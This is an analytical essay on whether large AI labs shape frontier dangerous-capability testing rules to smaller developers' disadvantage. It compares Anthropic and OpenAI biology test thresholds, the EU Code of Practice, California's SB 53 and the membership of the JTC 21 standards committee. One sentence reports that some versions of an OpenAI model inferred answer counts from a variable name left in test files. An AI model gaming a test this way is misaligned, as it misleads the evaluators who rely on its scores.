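# Large AI Labs' Influence on Frontier Testing Standards and Its Effect on Smaller Developers

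## Dangerous-capability tests and the dispute over who sets them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer commonly runs a dangerous capability assessment, which tests whether the model could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or could cause such harm itself. Companies began doing this voluntarily, under policies they wrote themselves. California and the European Union have since legally required the largest developers to assess such risks.

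Few people outside the leading companies have run dangerous-capability tests on a frontier model. The officials and committees who write the rules therefore rely heavily on those companies' knowledge, staff and methods, and people disagree about how this affects other developers.

### One assessment, from threat to verdict

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a system card as a technical report on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system. The biology and chemistry section shows a whole testing pipeline, from threat scenarios through test tasks and human comparison scores to the final report.

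Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) starts from two scenarios. In CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the model to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. In CB-2, a well-funded team develops a new weapon, using the model in place of one of the few world-class specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic already treated its recent models as having CB-1 abilities and applied safeguards to match, so the open question was whether Mythos 5.1 had CB-2 abilities.

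Nobody can test CB-2 directly without developing a weapon, so the tests use substitute tasks. Experts and non-experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help, an exercise known as red teaming. The experts rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked alongside specialists in language models for 16 hours to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'.

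Other tasks needed no human partner. For one, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished data on RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out its full ability. A model that refuses a question scores badly even if it could have answered, so for red teaming and the CB-1 tests Anthropic relied largely on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. On the RNA task, it gave the final model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and ran eight attempts. It also tried a more generous setting with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded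 reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but Anthropic added the extra time and the old reports together, so their effects can't be separated.

Anthropic compared the model's scores with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Dyno had given them the RNA task and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. The model's average passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and one attempt beat the best human score on prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top of that job market on tasks of this kind.

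Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. The company considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and it gave great weight to the human testers' findings: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreadings of the scientific literature, and guessed numbers stated with confidence. The CB-2 threshold is defined in terms of replacing scarce experts, and no test score establishes that a model has reached it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made much the same complaint about the successor model, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed that the newer model also belonged below CB-2, but asked what higher score would have put it above.

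Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the company's risk determination but criticises the testing behind it. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The post estimates that the humans in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic also disclosed no judgement on the biology from a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a model or audits the developer's tests), although it had brought in outsiders for other risks.

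### The same tests with different bars

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after Anthropic's report. OpenAI's two levels for biology resemble Anthropic's. "High" covers helping novices create known threats, and "Critical" covers helping experts create new ones. The companies share some tests but make different choices within them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used a set of virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic set its threshold at 22.1%, the average score of the experts who had taken the test, while OpenAI used 31%, an estimate of the 80th-percentile expert's score. The difference hardly matters here because both models scored above 55%.

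It matters more on a task that both companies got from Dyno, in which a model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. Anthropic gave its model no labelled examples and no internet access, and asked whether the model's own reasoning could beat a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. Mythos 5.1 cleared that bar. OpenAI supplied 5,000 labelled examples and web search, and scored the answers by how well they ranked the shells. ESM-2 alone got 0.288 on this scale, OpenAI set its bar at 0.600, and Astra got 0.528. So one company reported a result above its threshold and the other a result below, on two versions of what is nominally one test. Had OpenAI asked only for a better score than ESM-2's, Astra would have passed easily. (The comparison is loose, since labelled examples make ESM-2 easier to beat.)

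How a lab counts refusals can also decide a result. On OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as successes as a precaution, which raised the score to 90%.

There is no agreed way to settle such choices. OpenAI called its thresholds for three new tests of the Critical level preliminary. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, along with some experimental data for one of the tests. A regulator that wrote either company's threshold into a rule would make a judgement call binding.

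### Kinds of rule

People in this field use "standard" for anything from a company's policy to an act of parliament. These differ greatly in who writes them and what consequences they have.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The developer itself | Criticism, and legal trouble only where a law holds the company to its own framework |
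| Industry guideline | Companies acting together | No legal penalty; perhaps pressure from other members |
| Code of practice | In the EU's case, independent experts working with officials and industry | Signing is voluntary, but a developer that stays out must show in some other way that it obeys the law |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards organisation, with many members from industry | Usually no penalty, but the company has to prove by its own means that it meets the law |
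| Law | A legislature | Fines or orders from a public authority |

Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework, whereas neither company could amend a statute. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further change, to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons that was applied to Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later. These changes don't prove bad faith, since tests do go out of date.

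Industry guidelines come from groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. The main European code, the Code of Practice of July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, including the strictest duties, which apply to "systemic-risk" models. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

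A single set of tests can serve several sets of rules at once. In addition to its voluntary policy, Anthropic keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code. It judged Mythos 5.1 against both documents together.

### Who builds the models

The incumbents are the large, established frontier developers, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Entrants are startups and smaller companies that build, or want to build, models able to compete with theirs. Examples are Thinking Machines Lab, a US company founded by former OpenAI staff, and Mistral in France. Open-weight developers, including Mistral and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and change the models.

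These groups only partly overlap. Mistral is both an entrant and an open-weight developer, while Alibaba is an open-weight developer but enormous. A rule that is hard on open-weight developers may therefore hurt some very rich companies, whereas high compliance costs hurt small developers whether or not they publish weights. Complaints about "smaller developers" often fail to distinguish between these two problems.

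### The two claims

Critics argue that testing rules can favor incumbents even if nobody acts in bad faith. A rule has to specify tasks, effort, comparison groups and thresholds, or at least describe what good ones look like, and nearly all the worked examples come from incumbents. Their methods become the default, and a developer that uses a different one has to justify it. Incumbents have also already paid for their testing pipelines, while an entrant would have to find unpublished laboratory data, panels of scientists with doctorates and specialist contractors. Much of that cost is the same for a company of fifty people as for one of five thousand. Incumbents that recognize this have a motive to support demanding rules, because the rules cost their competitors more than they cost them. Economists call this tactic "raising rivals' costs". Open-weight developers have a further disadvantage.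 Anthropic considers the CB-1 risk low partly because it screens requests to its models as they arrive, but an open-weight developer can't screen requests to a model running on someone else's computer.

Defenders of the labs' role can cite the same evidence. Shared tests would spare entrants from having to build what they could not build alone. SecureBio's virology questions already come with scores from 36 experts, so a startup that uses them need not recruit its own. Tests also prove unreliable, and the people who run them on frontier models are usually the first to notice. OpenAI is retiring one partly because some versions of its model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name left in the test files. Anthropic plans to drop a test of DNA-screening evasion because it doubts that a good score means a working virus. Rules written without such people could force everyone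 to keep using flawed tests. The companies' different thresholds also support the case for a common standard, because a newcomer cannot know what a regulator will accept while each company sets its own.

I find neither case easy to dismiss on the strength of two system cards.

### Capture, and three separate questions

Critics usually call what they fear regulatory capture, the steering of rules toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) takes a similar definition from the scholars Carpenter and Moss and extends it to intellectual dominance, where officials come to see a problem as the industry sees it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard explanation that concentrated industries have more resources than the scattered public and more reason to lobby. It considers AI especially vulnerable because the technology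 moves fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. It also observes that big technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers, which is a reason to be slower to assume a deliberate scheme.

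In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time and had its own stake in the matter. The charge has returned with the three companies' plan for their own standards body. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 (2026) reported fears that the body would keep competitors, especially open-weight developers, from taking part in setting standards.

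"Capture" is a difficult term partly because some definitions are much wider. *Law Proofing the Future* also quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who broadly defines capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a lab that sends a useful comment to a consultation has taken part in capture. The evidence has to settle three narrower questions.

Whether the large labs have influence depends on who sits on the committees, whose documents the drafters borrow from, and whose objections change the text.

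To tell whether the large labs' influence makes their own methods the norm, we need to compare what a rule requires with what the labs were already doing, and check whether another sound method would also satisfy it. Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds on the same virology questions, so we also need to ask which lab's method became the norm.

Whether smaller developers are worse off as a result depends on how the money and staff time they spend, and the releases they delay or abandon, compare with the benefits of exemptions and any savings from shared tests.

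Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A rule could copy an incumbent's testing pipeline exactly without harming a startup that is exempt from it. Academics could also draft a rule without any company's involvement and still put a small developer out of business by requiring expert trials it cannot afford.

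## How a company's own testing method becomes the standard

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, when no law required a developer to have one. California now holds large developers to policies of this kind, and the first commitment in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is to adopt one. The steps in between mostly led more people to expect a developer to have such a policy and made the consequences of not having one more serious, but few produced a new way of testing models.

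### From private policy to public promise

The idea of tying safeguards to a model's tested capabilities began outside the large labs. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) credit it to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and especially to the researcher Paul Christiano. In a typical policy, the developer names the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, commits to testing for them, lists the safeguards it would then add, and promises to pause if it cannot put them in place. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the US government's Biosafety Levels, which set the containment measures a laboratory needs for the biological agents it handles. OpenAI published its version of the policy in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

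Before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the British government asked frontier developers to describe their policies and published a list of nine safety practices. The first was "responsible capability scaling", a generic name for this kind of policy. That October the G7 (2023) issued a code of conduct asking developers to test at several points in a model's life and to watch for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

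At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt policies like Anthropic's. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the Seoul commitments as high-level, with no guidance on implementation and no oversight. Signatories pledged to test models before release and to stop development if they could not guarantee safety, but they could decide for themselves how to test.

The Frontier Model Forum, the large labs' industry group, has supplied some of the missing detail. In 2025 it began publishing a series of technical reports on how to put such policies into practice, covering capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessors. The reports are not binding, but they may still matter in law because European and Californian rules both refer to practices the industry accepts, and a document the largest developers produced together is good evidence of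 what they accept.

### How law gives existing practice its force

The EU's AI Act contains little detail on how to test a model. Soder and Prović explain that legislators kept it broad so that it would not go out of date, and required "state-of-the-art" measures without listing them. Standards committees would normally fill in the details, but that can take years, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

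Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, a general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's duties, as far as the standard covers them. Once a standard is finished, a developer whose method is in it can cite it to show compliance, while a rival with an equally good method has to persuade the regulator without that presumption. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" itself, without relying on industry-heavy committees, and under the European Commission's *Article 41* these create the same presumption.

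The Code of Practice has a weaker effect. Early in the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In practice the difference may be small, because the Commission tells developers on its page *GPAI code of practice* that they can rely on the chapter to meet their obligations. Soder and Prović expected most developers to do so, since those that don't may face closer scrutiny, and a breach of the Act can cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

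Under Article 56 of the Act, the EU's AI Office may also invite "all providers of general-purpose AI models" and the relevant national authorities to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". This gives the companies a more direct role than academics or civil society, though no more than the national authorities, and independent experts wrote the text. The companies could not have escaped the duties by stalling, because Article 56 would have let the Commission impose common rules if the Code had come late or proved inadequate.

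Company practice also shapes the standard through the Code's definitions. The glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce such risks. It defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Signatories' model evaluations, elicitation and modelling of how harm might happen must be at least state of the art.

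Under the first definition, a method becomes best practice when developers agree on it, regardless of what regulators or academics think. The second definition gives developers less control, because a university or a government institute can also be at the forefront. But the forefront moves as tests improve, so if an incumbent pays for a better test, other signatories may have to match it, including small ones that had no say in its design.

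The Code allows other methods. A signatory may use a less advanced one if it can conclusively rule out the risk that way. Under the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, regulators and developers should also consider wider adoption of any alternative that is equally safe and more efficient. A signatory must be ready to justify its choice of method whether it relies on best practice, the state of the art or something newer, so on paper at least, a developer that follows the incumbents must still give its reasons.

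California reached a similar result by another path. After Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, a state working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". The legislature then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies a role in checking the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

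The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework. According to Lawfare's summary, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices ("industry-consensus best practices" in the statute). This is looser than a duty to follow them, and a developer could presumably explain why it departs from the consensus. But it would still have to address a consensus that other companies had formed.

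SB 53 also makes each company's framework enforceable against that company, which gives developers some reason to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer can satisfy the duty to disclose risk assessments with a system card of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI already publish.

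Anthropic endorsed the final bill and noted that the requirements largely matched what the company was already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the same point about major companies generally, and considers it a benefit that the law holds them all to practices they already claimed to follow. It also suggests that startups may adopt these practices even where the law doesn't require them to, because customers, investors and buyers will come to expect them. This is a forecast, but it describes how large companies' practices could spread to companies that the law exempts.

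### The Code beside three company frameworks

Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's measures with company frameworks, including Anthropic's from May 2025, OpenAI's from April and Google DeepMind's from September. The Code came out in July, so it could have drawn on the first two but not the third. The table compares the Code's main testing rules with those frameworks and with the companies' published test reports.

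| Part of the testing pipeline | What matches | What the Code adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control, including through AI that improves AI | Harmful manipulation, for every signatory; a search for risks beyond the list | The number and detail of threat scenarios |
| Thresholds | Levels defined by what a model can do | Levels must be measurable, the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, and the developer must allow a safety margin | Where each level lies |
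| Elicitation | Prompting, tools, extra training, versions with few safeguards | Effort that at least matches the attackers in the scenario | Hours, computing power and number of attempts |
| Testers | A skilled in-house team | Independent outside testers as well, with two exceptions | Which outsiders, and which tests they run |
| Report | Methods, scores and human comparisons | A report to the AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant test | Much of what the public gets to see |

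The Code most closely matches the labs' policies in its overall design, in which a developer sets capability levels in advance, tests the model against them and decides whether to release it. Soder and Prović write that the Code's required framework mirrors the policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had, but is more specific. Some of the Code's vocabulary also comes from the labs. It calls for developers to give testers the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version", and Anthropic uses the term "helpful-only" for the model it uses in much of its biology testing.

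The risk lists match less closely. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks. OpenAI had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and had just dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its framework. Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so that item did not come from OpenAI's list at the time. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September. The Code may have prompted that, or both may reflect the same concerns.

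The Code also adds a rule on outside testers. A developer may skip them only if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. As the previous section noted, Anthropic disclosed no outside judgement of Mythos 5.1 in biology. That alone does not show a breach, because developers send the fuller report to the AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

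The Code settles few of the choices on which Anthropic and OpenAI differed in September. Either company's threshold on the virology questions could satisfy it, if suitably justified, and so could either version of the virus-shell task. The Code warns that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, and tells developers to give their testers the means to find and fix them. But it has no rule on whether to count a refusal as a correct answer, the choice that put Astra above OpenAI's threshold on laboratory knowledge.

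In one respect, the Code now holds Anthropic to an older version of its own approach, because it still requires measurable levels while the company's voluntary policy now puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds. An incumbent can afford to maintain a separate framework for compliance, but a company that controlled the rule would be unlikely to create that need for itself.

### Testing the step from resemblance to entrenchment

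These similarities show that the Code's drafters and the large labs think alike, but not why. Anyone listing the ways a capable model might help kill thousands of people would probably include biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a shared list of dangers is weak evidence of copying. A match on an arbitrary detail, such as Anthropic's exact threshold on the virology questions, would be much stronger evidence. The Code contains no such detail, since it leaves thresholds and scoring rules to each developer.

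Government documents are another possible source. The G7 text from 2023 warns that AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", and the Code's entry on weapons refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Samwald and colleagues state that their list takes international approaches into account. Soder and Prović likewise see the Code as formalising norms that governments and companies had already agreed on together. But by the time the G7 code appeared, leading developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House and their chief executives had met officials there. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the result a "coevolution" of governments and companies. That description seems fair, and it is hard to say who influenced whom.

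Rules on two continents may resemble each other partly because the same small group of specialists thinks about both. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, had co-written *From Principles to Rules* the year before. *From Principles to Rules* recommends leaving most testing detail to developers for now, and the Code largely does so. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, later worked on *Trust but Verify*, the study of California's law. This overlap differs from company control, although specialists who spend years studying the labs' methods may come to see testing as the labs do. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, but this shows little more than how small the field is.

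A better drafting record could separate these explanations. It would trace each clause through the successive drafts and show who proposed it, what evidence they gave, who objected, and why the chairs accepted or rejected the change. For example, the phrase "helpful-only" would look the same in the finished text whether a lab or a government institute had proposed it. If a lab suggested it to describe its usual procedure, company practice would have entered the rule. If a government institute asked for it because outside testers were getting only heavily guarded models, the drafters would have used a lab's term to require something a lab might prefer not to give.

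Rejected proposals would be the most useful entries in the record. Entrenchment means that a sound alternative loses because incumbents do not use it, so the record would need to show that someone proposed one and the drafters rejected it without a good technical reason. It would also need to include everyone's comments, not just those from companies. When five companies and three public institutes ask for the same change, someone who reads only the companies' letters could wrongly conclude that only companies wanted it.

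The public record offers little evidence of how particular comments changed the Code of Practice. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission describes about 1,000 stakeholders, written feedback and dedicated workshops for model developers. This shows who had a chance to comment but does not link any comment to a specific clause. Lobbying over particular drafts gives some further clues, but the chairs' reasons for each decision would be more useful.

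The incumbents' methods could also become entrenched later, during enforcement. The Code permits alternative methods, but the AI Office will have to decide whether each one is good enough. If its staff are comfortable only with tests that resemble the incumbents', the flexible wording will not help an entrant much. Outsiders will struggle to check whether this is happening, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public sees summaries at most.

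Private templates could have a similar effect. METR (2025), the non-profit behind the original idea, has published a model framework based on the Code and SB 53. METR interprets the Code as requiring developers to exceed best practice. Starting from this template could save a small company a good deal of work, but if every company does so, regulators may begin to treat its headings as standard.

### The argument from expertise

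Schuett and colleagues argue for relying on developers' knowledge. They distinguish specific rules, such as a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit, from broad principles, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. A specific rule works well when the regulator knows what behaviour is safe, but they argue that nobody knew this yet for dangerous-capability tests. The science was young, the risks were changing, and a detailed protocol might be obsolete soon after a legislature adopted it.

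Schuett and colleagues' best example is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. The techniques that work can differ between models, and a developer's own staff know which ones work on theirs. A regulator who prescribed one technique for everyone could get misleadingly low scores. Schuett and colleagues also think it is much easier to judge whether a company's safety case is adequate than to write the right procedure in advance. They would therefore have the law set principles, let developers propose ways to meet them, and give regulators the power to demand information and reject poor work. More specific rules would follow as regulators gained expertise.

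One of the argument's stated premises is that developers' incentives do not align with the public interest, hence the call for close oversight and independent testers. Schuett and colleagues warn regulators to watch for industry capture. They are particularly wary of leaving details to a standards body if industry dominates it, its process is opaque, and the government cannot take the task back. As a safeguard, they suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a standard earns a presumption of conformity.

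The safeguards depend on regulators learning enough to disagree with the companies, and that has been slow. Writing more than two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still say that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. A regulator without that expertise can check that a developer followed its own method, but may not be able to tell whether the method was any good, and is then likely to judge unfamiliar companies by comparison with familiar ones. *Law Proofing the Future* starts from the same shortage of knowledge but concludes that legislatures should mostly avoid writing rules for particular technologies and rely on general law, such as liability for harm. This would avoid fixing anyone's testing method in a statute, but liability law mostly operates after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback when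 the damage could be an epidemic.

The last premise on Schuett and colleagues' list is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, because they are a handful of companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. This premise is the weakest for smaller developers, since an entrant may have neither. Broad principles leave an entrant free to use a cheaper method of its own, but it may not learn whether the regulator will accept the tests until it has paid for them. Copying an incumbent's testing pipeline would be safer, even if no rule required it.

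## Who writes the European rules

Two separate processes fill in the details of the EU's AI Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes technical standards for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in settings such as schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the EU's AI Office led the drafting of the Code of Practice, which contains the rules on dangerous-capability tests. The best-known statistics on Big Tech's role in European rule-making are about JTC 21, but they are easily mistaken for evidence about the Code.

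JTC 21's work does not cover frontier model testing. In 2024 a CEN-CENELEC presentation listed generative AI as an expected addition to the committee's assignment, but the European Commission's revised 2025 request still concerned high-risk systems. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models have the Code instead. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, note that the Commission may later ask for standards on other parts of the Act. If it requests one on frontier testing, JTC 21 is the obvious committee to write it, so it still matters who sits on the committee and how they work.

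### How JTC 21 drafts a standard

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. To take part, a company joins a national body, typically for a fee, and takes a seat on its AI committee. That committee decides how the country votes on drafts and what comments it submits. It can also send experts to JTC 21's five working groups, which write the drafts.

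Working groups decide by consensus. Their experts do not represent their countries, and under a code of conduct they must work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even where their employers would prefer something else. CEN and CENELEC don't pay them or cover their travel. A finished draft goes to "enquiry", in which the national bodies vote and send comments that the working group may accept or reject. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it. Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Four European organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, may take part without joining a national body. They receive EU funding but have no vote.

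A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so place staff in several delegations. *Bias baked in*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites one expert who described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point and turned out to share a manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, so this did not give Microsoft three votes. But heads of delegation usually have time to attend everything, and their colleagues listen to them while deciding the national position.

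For a small company, the time standards work takes is probably a bigger problem than the fee. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil-society experts struggle to find the time and money. *Generative AI and international standardization* adds that full-time standards specialists can more easily advance their employers' aims because they know how to use the procedures. A startup engineer who joins to work on one standard has to learn those procedures first. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

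CEN and CENELEC have since shortened the process. With the standards already late, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of "already-active experts" would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments. After a successful enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would also skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. They consulted the four stakeholder organisations and call the change exceptional and temporary. Still, it favours people who could already attend regularly, and national bodies lose the chance to reject a text after its drafters have ignored their comments.

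### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had described as members, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined), 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%), and 13 came from civil society (9%).

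More than half the company representatives were European, and nearly a quarter worked for US corporations. Microsoft and IBM had four each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one current employee and two recent former employees. Huawei also had four. "Big Tech" in this debate therefore mostly means large sellers of software and cloud services. Of the three main incumbents in frontier AI, only Google appears in the count, and the report does not mention anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic.

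The sample is incomplete. The Commission put the membership at over 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name. The group sees no reason to expect some kinds of member to advertise their role more than others. That is open to doubt, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a commercial reason, which a civil servant lacks, to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn. However, national committees that publish their membership give some independent support. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives the corporate share as 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

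In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials accepted that industry made up the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later, however, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform only members can enter, and the Commission gave no response rate.

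Both counts could be right, because much depends on how the consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with industry. If all 24 had ticked "independent" on the questionnaire, the company share of the Observatory's sample would fall to 38%. Neither grouping is satisfactory, since a consultant may work for a multinational one month and a public agency the next, and JTC 21's consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

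Even a better headcount would be weak evidence of who shapes the text. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. A headcount would understate the companies' influence if those five are corporate staff and overstate it if they are academics. Only a drafting record of the kind described in the previous section could show who they are.

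### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not hold this information. In July, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September.

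Anjinho asked how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the standards when the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that it must monitor the work in detail. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. But the Commission maintained that the technical content was a matter for CEN and CENELEC.

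The Court has ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. To justify keeping drafts secret, the Commission argued that this ruling covers only standards the Commission has already cited, since a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. Under the Commission's argument, the public gains the right to read a standard only after the people who wrote it have finished, and nobody outside can find out which of them asked for what.

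CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached. It dealt with openness and did not dispute the count. They explained that their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body during the enquiry. They also described a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as more than they usually provide. Their confidentiality rule is somewhat narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory suggests. Corporate Europe Observatory's report quotes a ban on revealing other participants' identity or affiliation, but the full sentence applies to using information that is not in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent.

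On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. The decision does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21, because an ombudsman for EU institutions has no power to rule on a private organisation.

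### A standard the companies did not get

A dispute inside JTC 21 shows both the influence of large companies there and its limits. European committees prefer to start from existing international standards. According to a December 2023 report, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. For AI, the main candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. A Microsoft employee who had edited it also became editor of the corresponding European project.

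An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use 42001 as its quality-management standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, explained that companies offer their internal policies as drafting material because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to meet.

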